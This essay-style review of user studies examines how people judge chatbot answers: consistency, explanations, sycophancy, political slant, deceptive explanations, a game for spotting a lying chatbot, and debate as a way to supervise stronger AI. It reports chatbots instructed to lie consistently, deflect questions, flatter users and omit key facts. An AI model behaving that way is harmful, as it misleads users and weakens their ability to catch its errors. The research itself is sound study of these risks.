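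Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, examined that last step. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three. Participants could search the web. For about half, the chatbot was warm, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis and emotional words, and for the rest it gave the same information neutrally.

Yazan and colleagues found that perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. This is the best evidence here that users who see a mind in a chatbot follow its advice more, but it is indirect, because they measured how warm the chatbot seemed, not whether people saw a mind in it. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed significance, so warmth may have made people more agreeable in general rather than specifically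 worse at catching errors. Participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong also did not fall reliably.

Warmth can also backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI argued against a budget that experts had recommended, and between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget then rejected it. But a warm style on its own made the AI less persuasive. One suggested reason is that emojis made it seem less competent. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot also used emojis. Perhaps warmth persuades people who are unsure of a fact and have nothing else to go on, but distracts people who are weighing an argument.

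People may also trust a chatbot less when it presents itself as having a mind. In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that companion-like behaviour made people like a chatbot less and lowered their cognitive trust, meaning their confidence in its competence. Claims about its relationship with the user lowered both liking and cognitive trust, and claims about its own reasoning lowered cognitive trust. So people don't necessarily see a chatbot as more intelligent because it says it thinks. Participants again rated the chatbot, and the study didn't measure whether they followed its advice.

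The strongest predictor of agreement in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, a much more specific judgement than any view about minds. Participants gave this rating after each question. When they rated a question as hard, they were far less likely to agree with the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Some may have rejected the answer first and then decided that the question must have been hard. But if they judged the difficulty first, that judgement often misled them, because they also rejected many correct answers.

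## Does expecting a chatbot to be consistent help users catch its errors?

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study were poor at judging which questions were hard for a chatbot. Even users who can't judge this might notice when its answers conflict.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user on Monday that a medicine is safe with alcohol, and on Tuesday that it isn't. At least one answer must be wrong, whatever produced them. The user may learn more than that, depending on what they expect of the chatbot. If two strangers on a forum had given those answers, the user would conclude only that one of them was mistaken. If a single pharmacist had given both, the user would wonder whether the pharmacist knew the subject at all, and might doubt the pharmacist's other advice.

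Treating a chatbot as a speaker with one position can help users catch its errors, because users who regard every reply as a new random sample of words have less reason to compare replies and may dismiss a conflict as normal variation. But users who assume the chatbot has a settled view may see no need to ask twice, or may take a repeated answer as confirmation when the model is only repeating a mistake.

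### Contradictions within one answer

In Chen and colleagues' August 2025 task, participants answered two-option questions with help from a made-up chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a contradictory reply, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% of the time when it contradicted itself. After a contradictory explanation, they were also less confident in their own answer (4.68 out of 7, compared with 5.24), spent about 20 seconds longer on the question, and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43% versus 22%). So people noticed contradictions and acted on them, but they still gave the same answer as Theta most of the time.

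Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference to how often participants agreed with it. They agreed with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The study used questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers probably often matched what participants already believed. This may explain why they agreed with the wrong answers more often.

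Noticing contradictions did not make participants more accurate. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that consistency affected accuracy, but the figures in their appendix are 45.1% for consistent replies and 44.9% for contradictory ones. The design makes this unsurprising. If participants agree with a share *a*ᵣ of the right answers and a share *a*ᵥᵥ of the wrong ones, and Theta is right half the time, then

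accuracy = ½ · *a*ᵣ + ½ · (1 − *a*ᵥᵥ) = ½ + ½ · (*a*ᵣ − *a*ᵥᵥ).

Looking for contradictions makes a user more accurate only if a chatbot's wrong answers contain them more often than its right answers do. Contradictions were equally common in the right and wrong answers that participants judged, so those who became warier of contradictions rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

There is some evidence that chatbots contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, devised the task that Chen and colleagues adapted. They had ChatGPT justify both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 questions, and let contradictions arise on their own. Three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the justifications for right answers did.

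In a study of 308 US adults, participants agreed with 83.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was contradictory. Each question had two options, so participants who rejected a wrong answer chose the right one. Their accuracy on these questions was therefore 16.7% with consistent explanations and 30.3% with contradictory ones.

This result depends on only three questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons. Chen and colleagues distributed contradictions at random in their experiment, which makes that explanation less likely. A bigger uncertainty is how often contradictions reveal errors in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and a model may contradict itself more when arguing for an answer it would not have chosen than when making its own mistake.

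### Explanations and sources

Users can spot a contradiction of this kind only if the chatbot explains its answer, but explanations also persuade users. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column below gives participants' average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers, which were equally common.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
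|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made users more likely to agree with the chatbot's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. But Kim and colleagues found that these sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, which isn't true of every link a chatbot provides.

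Most participants (189 of 308) also never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

### Does the expectation itself help?

Some of Chen and colleagues' participants watched the video that presents language models as machines before they did the task. They agreed with 57% of Theta's contradictory answers, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups, and with 87% of its consistent answers. Their overall reliance on Theta was no different from that of the other groups. The video seems to have made people distinguish more between contradictory and consistent answers without making them more distrustful in general. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately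 for each video.

We can't conclude that people reacted more strongly to contradictions because they saw less of a mind. Those who reacted most strongly had just heard in the machine video that a model predicts the next word, which seems to count against expecting a chatbot to have a position. But the video had not lowered the mental capacities that people attributed to language models.

The video's content doesn't settle the question either. It explained that a model picks at random among the most probable words, so it can respond differently to the same input. This might make contradictions seem normal. But the tool video also mentioned randomness, as a way to get new suggestions by asking again, and Chen and colleagues report no similar effect for that video.

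Perhaps people assume that a speaker whose statements conflict meant something sensible, but are less charitable towards a machine. Or the machine video may have made them read more closely. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and the result needs repeating because it comes from one study in which people had watched the video shortly beforehand.

A more basic difficulty is that readers can spot a contradiction within a paragraph without thinking of the text as anyone's view, as they could in an encyclopedia or a medicine leaflet. Neither experiment measured how consistent participants expected Theta to be. To test directly whether expecting consistency helps users catch errors, researchers could tell some people that a chatbot has settled views and others that every answer is generated afresh, then show both groups conflicting answers from separate conversations.

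### Asking again

Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT in June 2024, and some of them did compare answers. One wanted to know whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, asked about the individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the correct answer.

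Asking follow-up questions rarely helped the group as a whole. Participants answered three questions, then answered them again using suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they kept the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

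How much more confident should a repeated answer make someone? Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A user asks how many hours to wait after a drink before taking a medicine, and the chatbot's first answer has a probability of 0.8 of being right. The user then asks again in a new conversation. The chatbot repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

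Pr(first answer right, given the same answer again) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70) = 0.76 / 0.90 ≈ 84%

If a chatbot's first answer is right 80% of the time, and its second answer differs 5% of the time when the first is right and 30% of the time when the first is wrong, then a first answer followed by a different one has a 40% chance of being right: (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.04 / 0.10.

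Agreement between the chatbot's answers raises the user's confidence by only four percentage points, while disagreement halves it. Conflicting answers are therefore a strong warning, but the user would see them only 10% of the time. Out of 100 such questions, the chatbot would get 20 wrong at first and repeat the same wrong answer on 14 of those 20.

The user also can't tell from a conflict which answer is right. If the two conversations are independent, each answer has the same 40% chance of being right, and there is a 20% chance that both are wrong. The user still has to consult a leaflet or a pharmacist.

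These figures depend on how much more often the chatbot repeats right answers than wrong ones. If it repeated right answers 98% of the time and wrong ones 90% of the time, agreement would raise the user's confidence only to 81%, and the answers would conflict less than 4% of the time. If it repeated both equally often, asking again would not help the user tell whether the first answer was right. Chen and colleagues created the equivalent within single answers by making contradictions as common in right answers as in wrong ones.

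The calculation also assumes that the user repeats the question without objecting to the answer. When users stated an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct sums more readily than wrong ones. If a model like this changed its answer after an objection, the change would be slight evidence that the first answer had been right.

People who notice a difference don't always blame the chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Half of the 24 participants noticed no difference, and those who did tended to attribute it to the task or to how they had written their prompts. This resembles the habit Dennett observed of looking for an innocent explanation first.

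### What one answer reveals

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, provide indirect evidence that real models repeat right answers more often than wrong ones. They gave multiple-choice questions to two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the option it chose. If the software picked options at random according to these probabilities, the recorded probability would be the share of runs that ended in that answer.

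Steyvers and colleagues tested whether these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both models scored about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 78% on trivia questions, though that score used the probability it assigned to its answer being true when asked to check it.

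Users don't normally see these probabilities. When 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, they scored only 59 to 60% on the same measure. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The explanations conveyed very little of the useful information in the probabilities about which answers to doubt.

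Longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Another 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and in how certain they sounded. Their confidence was highest with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), lower with short ones (24 to 34 words), and lowest when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". They scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 57% with none.

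People who can say a lot about a medicine usually know something about it, so it is reasonable to treat length as a sign of a person's knowledge. But a language model can write 100 words in support of almost anything, as Kim and colleagues' justifications for wrong answers show. Fluency may mislead users in the same way. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people equate smooth, grammatical writing with intelligence and reliability, and that confident, consistent replies build trust over time whether or not anyone can verify them. The claim about fluency has less direct support than the claim about length, because the paper is conceptual and Steyvers and colleagues varied length rather than fluency.

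People were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's own probability, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Realising that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people much if they have no better one.

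### From one answer to the next

People also use one answer to predict how good the next will be. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with 18,972 judgements. For each one, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

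For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a chatbot's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, probably wouldn't affect anyone's view of the chatbot's arithmetic. People generalise when the questions seem related, and Vafa and colleagues concentrated the rest of the study on pairs where this was likely.

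Errors had more influence than correct answers. Using a model trained on these judgements, Vafa and colleagues predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Errors on easy questions may be especially damaging. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard.

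These inferences are sensible when made about a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus. But a language model's abilities can be much less even. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly worked out a player's final position after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. It also correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to say which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games for skipping school. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

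In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants similarly expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Expecting a chatbot to be consistent can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic calculus and get wrong answers, while a user of the first may learn to use it only for arithmetic and so avoid them.

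To measure the effect, Vafa and colleagues gave each belief a score,

score = *y* · *b* + α · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*),

where *b* is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Believing in a right answer and doubting a wrong one both earn points, and α sets how much doubting a wrong answer counts. A high α suits someone who would use the model only when nearly certain that it was right, as one might with a question about a medicine.

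People's predicted beliefs fitted GPT-4 best out of eight models when α was 1, but worst when α was high enough to represent someone who needs 99% certainty. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about larger models when mistakes have serious consequences. However, the normalised scores at that level differed only slightly, from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs came from the trained model rather than directly from people. Today's models make fewer errors than GPT-4 did, but users may be no better at predicting where the remaining errors will be.

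Some users limit how far they generalise. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people described how their trust changed after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Trust had not changed for 49% of them, had fallen slightly for 20%, and had fallen a lot for 31%. Many said their trust depended on what was at stake. Those whose trust had not changed may have ignored the errors or expected them all along.

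Other users judge every answer by whether they trust chatbots in general. When Yazan and colleagues asked their 199 participants to explain their decisions, 19 said they trusted chatbots by default and 31 said they distrusted them. One participant who trusted them mentioned using ChatGPT throughout the day.

### An assistant that is wrong and sticks to it

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant earns people's trust and then starts giving false answers. Over three rounds, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered nine questions about a robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. All could watch short news and history videos containing the answers, and two of the three groups could also question an assistant with access to the videos.

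For one of these groups, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave false answers in the third, when it was right only about 10% of the time. The researchers had instructed it to be plausible, specific and confident, and to stick to anything false it had said. Looking for contradictions would have helped little against an assistant that followed these instructions.

In the third round, people who had an assistant but had not watched the relevant part of a video got only about 20% of the questions right, around 30 percentage points worse than people who had also skipped it but had no assistant. Those who did watch the relevant part lost only 5 to 9 points, so an independent source protected people well when they used it.

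Most participants showed little sign of noticing the false answers. Their average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5, about the same as with a helpful assistant or no assistant. Møller and colleagues did not ask them whether they had spotted the false answers, so the evidence comes from what participants did. They asked the false assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of questions about short videos and 13.8% of questions about longer ones, compared with 7.9% and 9.9% in the same round with the helpful assistant. So some people probably became suspicious. But for 40% of the questions about short videos and 51% of those about longer ones, people asked the false assistant and didn't open a video.

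Their trust was reasonable, since the assistant had been right over 90% of the time in the first two rounds. A colleague with that record would probably have earned the same trust. Møller and colleagues therefore attribute the result to early help followed by later failure, and don't claim that people would believe an assistant that had been wrong from the start.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested an assistant much closer to that case and gave participants feedback as they went along. When the unhelpful assistant disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question but only 35% of the time on the fourth. A helpful assistant's success rate rose from 80% to 95% over the same questions. People can therefore learn how far to trust an assistant when they find out whether it was right. Neither the video study nor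 Kim and colleagues' experiment gave participants that information. But on a final question, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of those it disagreed with, probably because they were less sure of their own answers.

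## Can users tell when a chatbot is evading or deceiving them?

Users can't catch a consistent false story by looking for contradictions, but they may still notice other signs, such as a vague reply or a dodged question. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) used a detective game at an Italian science festival to test how well people notice such signs.

The player questions two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. In the story, one chatbot is guilty and may lie, while the other is innocent and must tell the truth. The player can ask each up to four questions, and neither chatbot has access to the other's conversation. The player then decides which one to shut off. Because the guilty chatbot doesn't have to lie in every answer, no single trick question can expose it.

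Players finished 415 games in three days and chose the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.566 × 0.434 / 415) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 52% and 61%. Players therefore seem to have done better than chance, but not by much. The formula treats all the games as independent. The real margin may be wider, because people could replay a story with the roles drawn again, and those waiting at the shared computer may have learned from watching.

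Accuracy was lowest, at 46.7%, in a story where the guilty chatbot also had to impersonate a superhero. But the differences between the three stories were small enough to be due to chance.

### Clues that players missed

The deceptive chatbot's answers did differ from the truthful one's. Hedging words such as "perhaps" appeared in 29.8% of them, compared with 16.6% of the truthful chatbot's answers. The deceptive chatbot also asked the player questions in return three times as often (0.36 per answer, compared with 0.12), and its answers were slightly shorter (71 words, compared with 75). Candussio and colleagues describe it as briefer, more hedged and less helpful, though they did not measure helpfulness separately.

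They then trained a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to pick out the deceptive chatbot from these three features and its use of trailing dots. They trained it on four fifths of the games and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every game had been used for testing. The model was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the players. Questions put back to the player were the strongest clue, followed by hedging. A simpler rule, always choosing the chatbot that wrote less, was right 60.8% of the time, which is too close to the players' rate to show a clear difference.

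The comparison with the statistical model is unfair to the players, because the model had learned from hundreds of games labelled with the right answer, while players found out who was guilty only after they had chosen. The clues were also faint. Over four answers, a player would see on average 1.2 hedged answers from the deceptive chatbot and 0.7 from the truthful one, and few people would notice a four-word difference in length. Players made little use of these clues, but people might learn to use them with practice.

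Most players concentrated on what the chatbots claimed. Players asked both chatbots much the same questions in 64.8% of games, and asked about details of the case, such as times or access logs, in 42.9%. Neither approach was associated with more correct choices, nor was asking more questions. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time.

Players who directly accused a chatbot, for instance of lying, were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. If accusations made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time, so the gap may be due to chance. Or perhaps players make accusations once they have made up their minds and stopped looking for evidence.

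The same clues may not work on other chatbots. Candussio and colleagues assigned the roles through hidden instructions, and in every story they told the guilty chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked about the key moment, so some of the deflection that the statistical model detected was written into the game. A chatbot that misleads people because of its training, or because a company has told it to leave something out, may not show this pattern. The game was also a public pilot in Italian that used one underlying model and didn't record players' age or experience. All the players knew that exactly one of the two chatbots was deceptive, and people who aren't expecting deception are probably less alert.

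### Agreement that seems objective

Chatbots often mislead people by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, then tested how this affects users. In one experiment, 800 US adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the model treat the participant's actions as justified in some conversations and unjustified in the others.

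Participants who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rating its competence 8% higher and its integrity, which covered how truthful and genuine it seemed, 9% higher.

Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues released under the same title in 2025, people who talked with the sycophantic version mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked with the critical one. But neither version was objective, because the instructions had fixed the verdict before the conversation began. These descriptions don't measure how many people had private doubts, but they suggest that participants could not easily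 distinguish a judgement of their case from a predetermined verdict.

Believing the adviser is objective may make matters worse. In another of the experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. A supportive reply did more to convince people they were in the right if they saw the adviser as objective. However, Cheng and colleagues measured this perception and did not vary it, so people who were easier to convince may also have been more inclined to call the adviser objective.

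A chatbot's humanlike style mattered much less than its verdict. In a similar experiment with 804 people, replies that sounded like a close friend had the same effect on participants' judgement of the dispute as replies in a neutral, machine-like style. A user who is wary only of chatbots that sound like friends would miss sycophancy in a neutral tone.

### Political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed a bias. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants formed opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare,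 public safety and services for veterans.

In the budget task, people moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these conflicted with their own. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

Afterwards, 54% of those who had talked with a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same about the neutral chatbot, because anyone who suspects all chatbots of bias would count as having detected it.

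Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between participants who recognised the bias and those who missed it, but they caution that the study may have been too small to detect one. The researchers also asked about the bias only after both tasks, so some participants may have recognised it too late to resist it.

The slant was probably hard to spot because it lay mostly in emphasis. All three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. But the conservative chatbot talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked more about fairness and economic need. A user could check every sentence, find nothing false, and still not notice which considerations were missing.

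People can also distrust parts of a message and still be persuaded by it. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, tested deceptive arguments on 602 people and had another ten think aloud as they read. One model argued for allowing the sale of cultured meat by citing a study that found an 82 to 87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions, but omitted that such a cut isn't yet technically feasible. The ten readers often doubted details such as statistics but accepted the argument because the overall story seemed plausible, and some felt that it had broadened their perspective. Ten people are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it may explain how Fisher and colleagues' participants could recognise a slant and still move towards it.

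### False explanations

An explanation can make a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

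A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The experiment measured changes in belief, so it gives only indirect evidence of how many people noticed the deception. Someone who recognized the deception would have kept their original rating, but on average ratings moved well away from the truth.

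Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many participants already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

Participants did resist one kind of deceptive explanation, in which the reasons did not support the conclusion. For example, a chatbot might argue that a medicine is safe with alcohol because it has been on sale for decades. People believed a false headline about 0.35 points less when its explanation was illogical in this way than when it was logical. There was no clear difference for true headlines. As with Theta's contradictions, people did better when they could find the flaw in the text itself, without outside knowledge.

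It is unclear whether knowing the subject helps users resist deception. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more when a deceptive explanation supported it. But Yeo and colleagues found that people who knew little about a topic changed their opinions most in response to some kinds of deception, including manipulated information. The findings may differ partly because people who feel well informed about a headline often aren't.

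### Does it help to look for a motive?

Treating a chatbot as a speaker with a position could help users notice omissions that they would miss by examining its style. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the shop's own brand of a medicine. A user who wonders why may then ask what it has left out, such as a cheaper alternative. As with Dennett's chess computer, the user can do this by supposing that the chatbot pursues certain goals, in this case the company's, and working out what a speaker with those goals would omit. The user doesn't have to believe that the chatbot wants anything.

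This argument is plausible but untested, since none of these experiments compared users who thought about a chatbot's motives with users who didn't. The detective game comes closest, because it gave every player a reason to think about motives. But motives couldn't help players choose, because the innocent chatbot had as much reason to sound convincing as the guilty one. Both were told that the one found guilty would be shut off permanently and that they should convince the detective to spare them.

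A user who suspects a motive might also ask the chatbot the same question twice to see whether its answer changes. The game provides little evidence about this check, because it involved comparing answers from two chatbots.

The case against ascribing motives to a chatbot is that users may pick the wrong one. The best evidence is that many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook a chatbot's agreement for an independent adviser's opinion. Looking for a dishonest motive would not necessarily have corrected the mistake, because a chatbot can flatter a user without anyone having intended it to. Sycophancy arises partly from training on human ratings.

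Hedging is also easy to misread. A user may take "perhaps" for the modesty of a careful pharmacist, although in the detective game the deceptive chatbot hedged more. Nobody has tested whether players read its hedges as modesty. But the opposite habit, treating a hedge as a sign of deception, would be worse in ordinary use. In the game, half of the answers came from the deceptive chatbot, so the chance that a hedged answer was one of them was

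0.298 / (0.298 + 0.166) ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that deceptive and honest answers contain hedges at the same rates elsewhere, but only one answer in 100 is deceptive. The chance that a hedged answer is deceptive is then

(0.01 × 0.298) / (0.01 × 0.298 + 0.99 × 0.166) ≈ 2%.

A user who treated every hedge as a sign of deception would be wrong 98% of the time. That user would also come to distrust honest expressions of doubt. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, these helped participants judge answers when the doubt expressed matched the model's own probabilities.

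Users may also mistake a company's rule for the chatbot's own conviction, though this too is conjecture. If the pharmacy's chatbot replies "I don't think it's right for me to discuss doses", a user may think it has a moral objection and stop asking, when in fact the company has forbidden the subject. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study were in a similar position, because hidden instructions had produced the chatbot's slant. The researchers asked them whether the chatbot was biased but didn't ask where they thought the bias came from.

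### When the chatbot's side is known

In some experiments, people know which side a chatbot is on. In a method called debate, researchers assign two models to argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the subject decides which answer is right. Supporters hope debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers usually compare it with a single advocate, a model assigned to argue for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

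*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested human judges on questions about short stories that the models could read and the judges could not. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion, the judges were right 88% of the time after the models debated, and 60% of the time without help. A single model arguing for one answer also improved their accuracy, but more capable models led to more errors when they argued for a false answer.

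Later experiments on factual claims about the world found smaller gains from debate and none from a single advocate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

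| Study | What judges heard | Accuracy without help | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Debate | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

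Judges in Rahman and colleagues' study followed a single advocate too readily. Combining the reported results shows that they ended up agreeing with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. When judges began with the right answer and the advocate argued against it, half of them abandoned it. They could question the advocate between its arguments, so questioning did not protect them here any more than it did in the detective game.

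Hearing a single advocate also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after hearing a single advocate, considerably worse.

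Carro and colleagues' results are less certain. Their percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate and about 80 heard a single advocate. With groups this small, the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% are not clearly different from each other or from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, which gave it more room to improve. But its improvement was statistically significant, and a weighted vote of several judges raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

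Debate might help because judges who know a model has an assigned side may stop treating its confidence as evidence and look only at its arguments. They would also have no reason to mistake its position for an independent opinion, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. The opponent may also supply whatever the first model leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which many of the errors people made after hearing a single advocate arose because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. A judge can't easily notice such an omission alone, but an opponent with access to the same evidence can point it out.

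The second explanation seems stronger. Carro and colleagues gave the rules to both the judge and the single advocate, so judges presumably knew that the advocate had a side to defend. Hearing the advocate still did not make them more accurate. But these experiments weren't designed to separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by showing two groups the same one-sided argument and telling only one group that the model had been assigned to make it.

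These single-advocate experiments are also a harsher test than ordinary use of most chatbots. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make this condition artificially weak. An ordinary chatbot gives the answer that its training makes most likely, which on many subjects is right far more than half the time, so following it would reduce users' accuracy less than following the advocate reduced the judges' accuracy. But a more capable chatbot can still mislead users when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the short-story experiment, judges agreed more often with stronger advocates and became less accurate as a result.

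## What does a user learn by asking a chatbot what it thinks or why it said something?

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain itself. Between people, this usually works well enough. A pharmacist who has called a medicine safe with alcohol can say that they checked the leaflet, or admit that they were guessing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that we generally assume people can report what is going on in their own minds. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites research going back to 1977 in which people confabulated, sincerely giving made-up explanations of their own behaviour.

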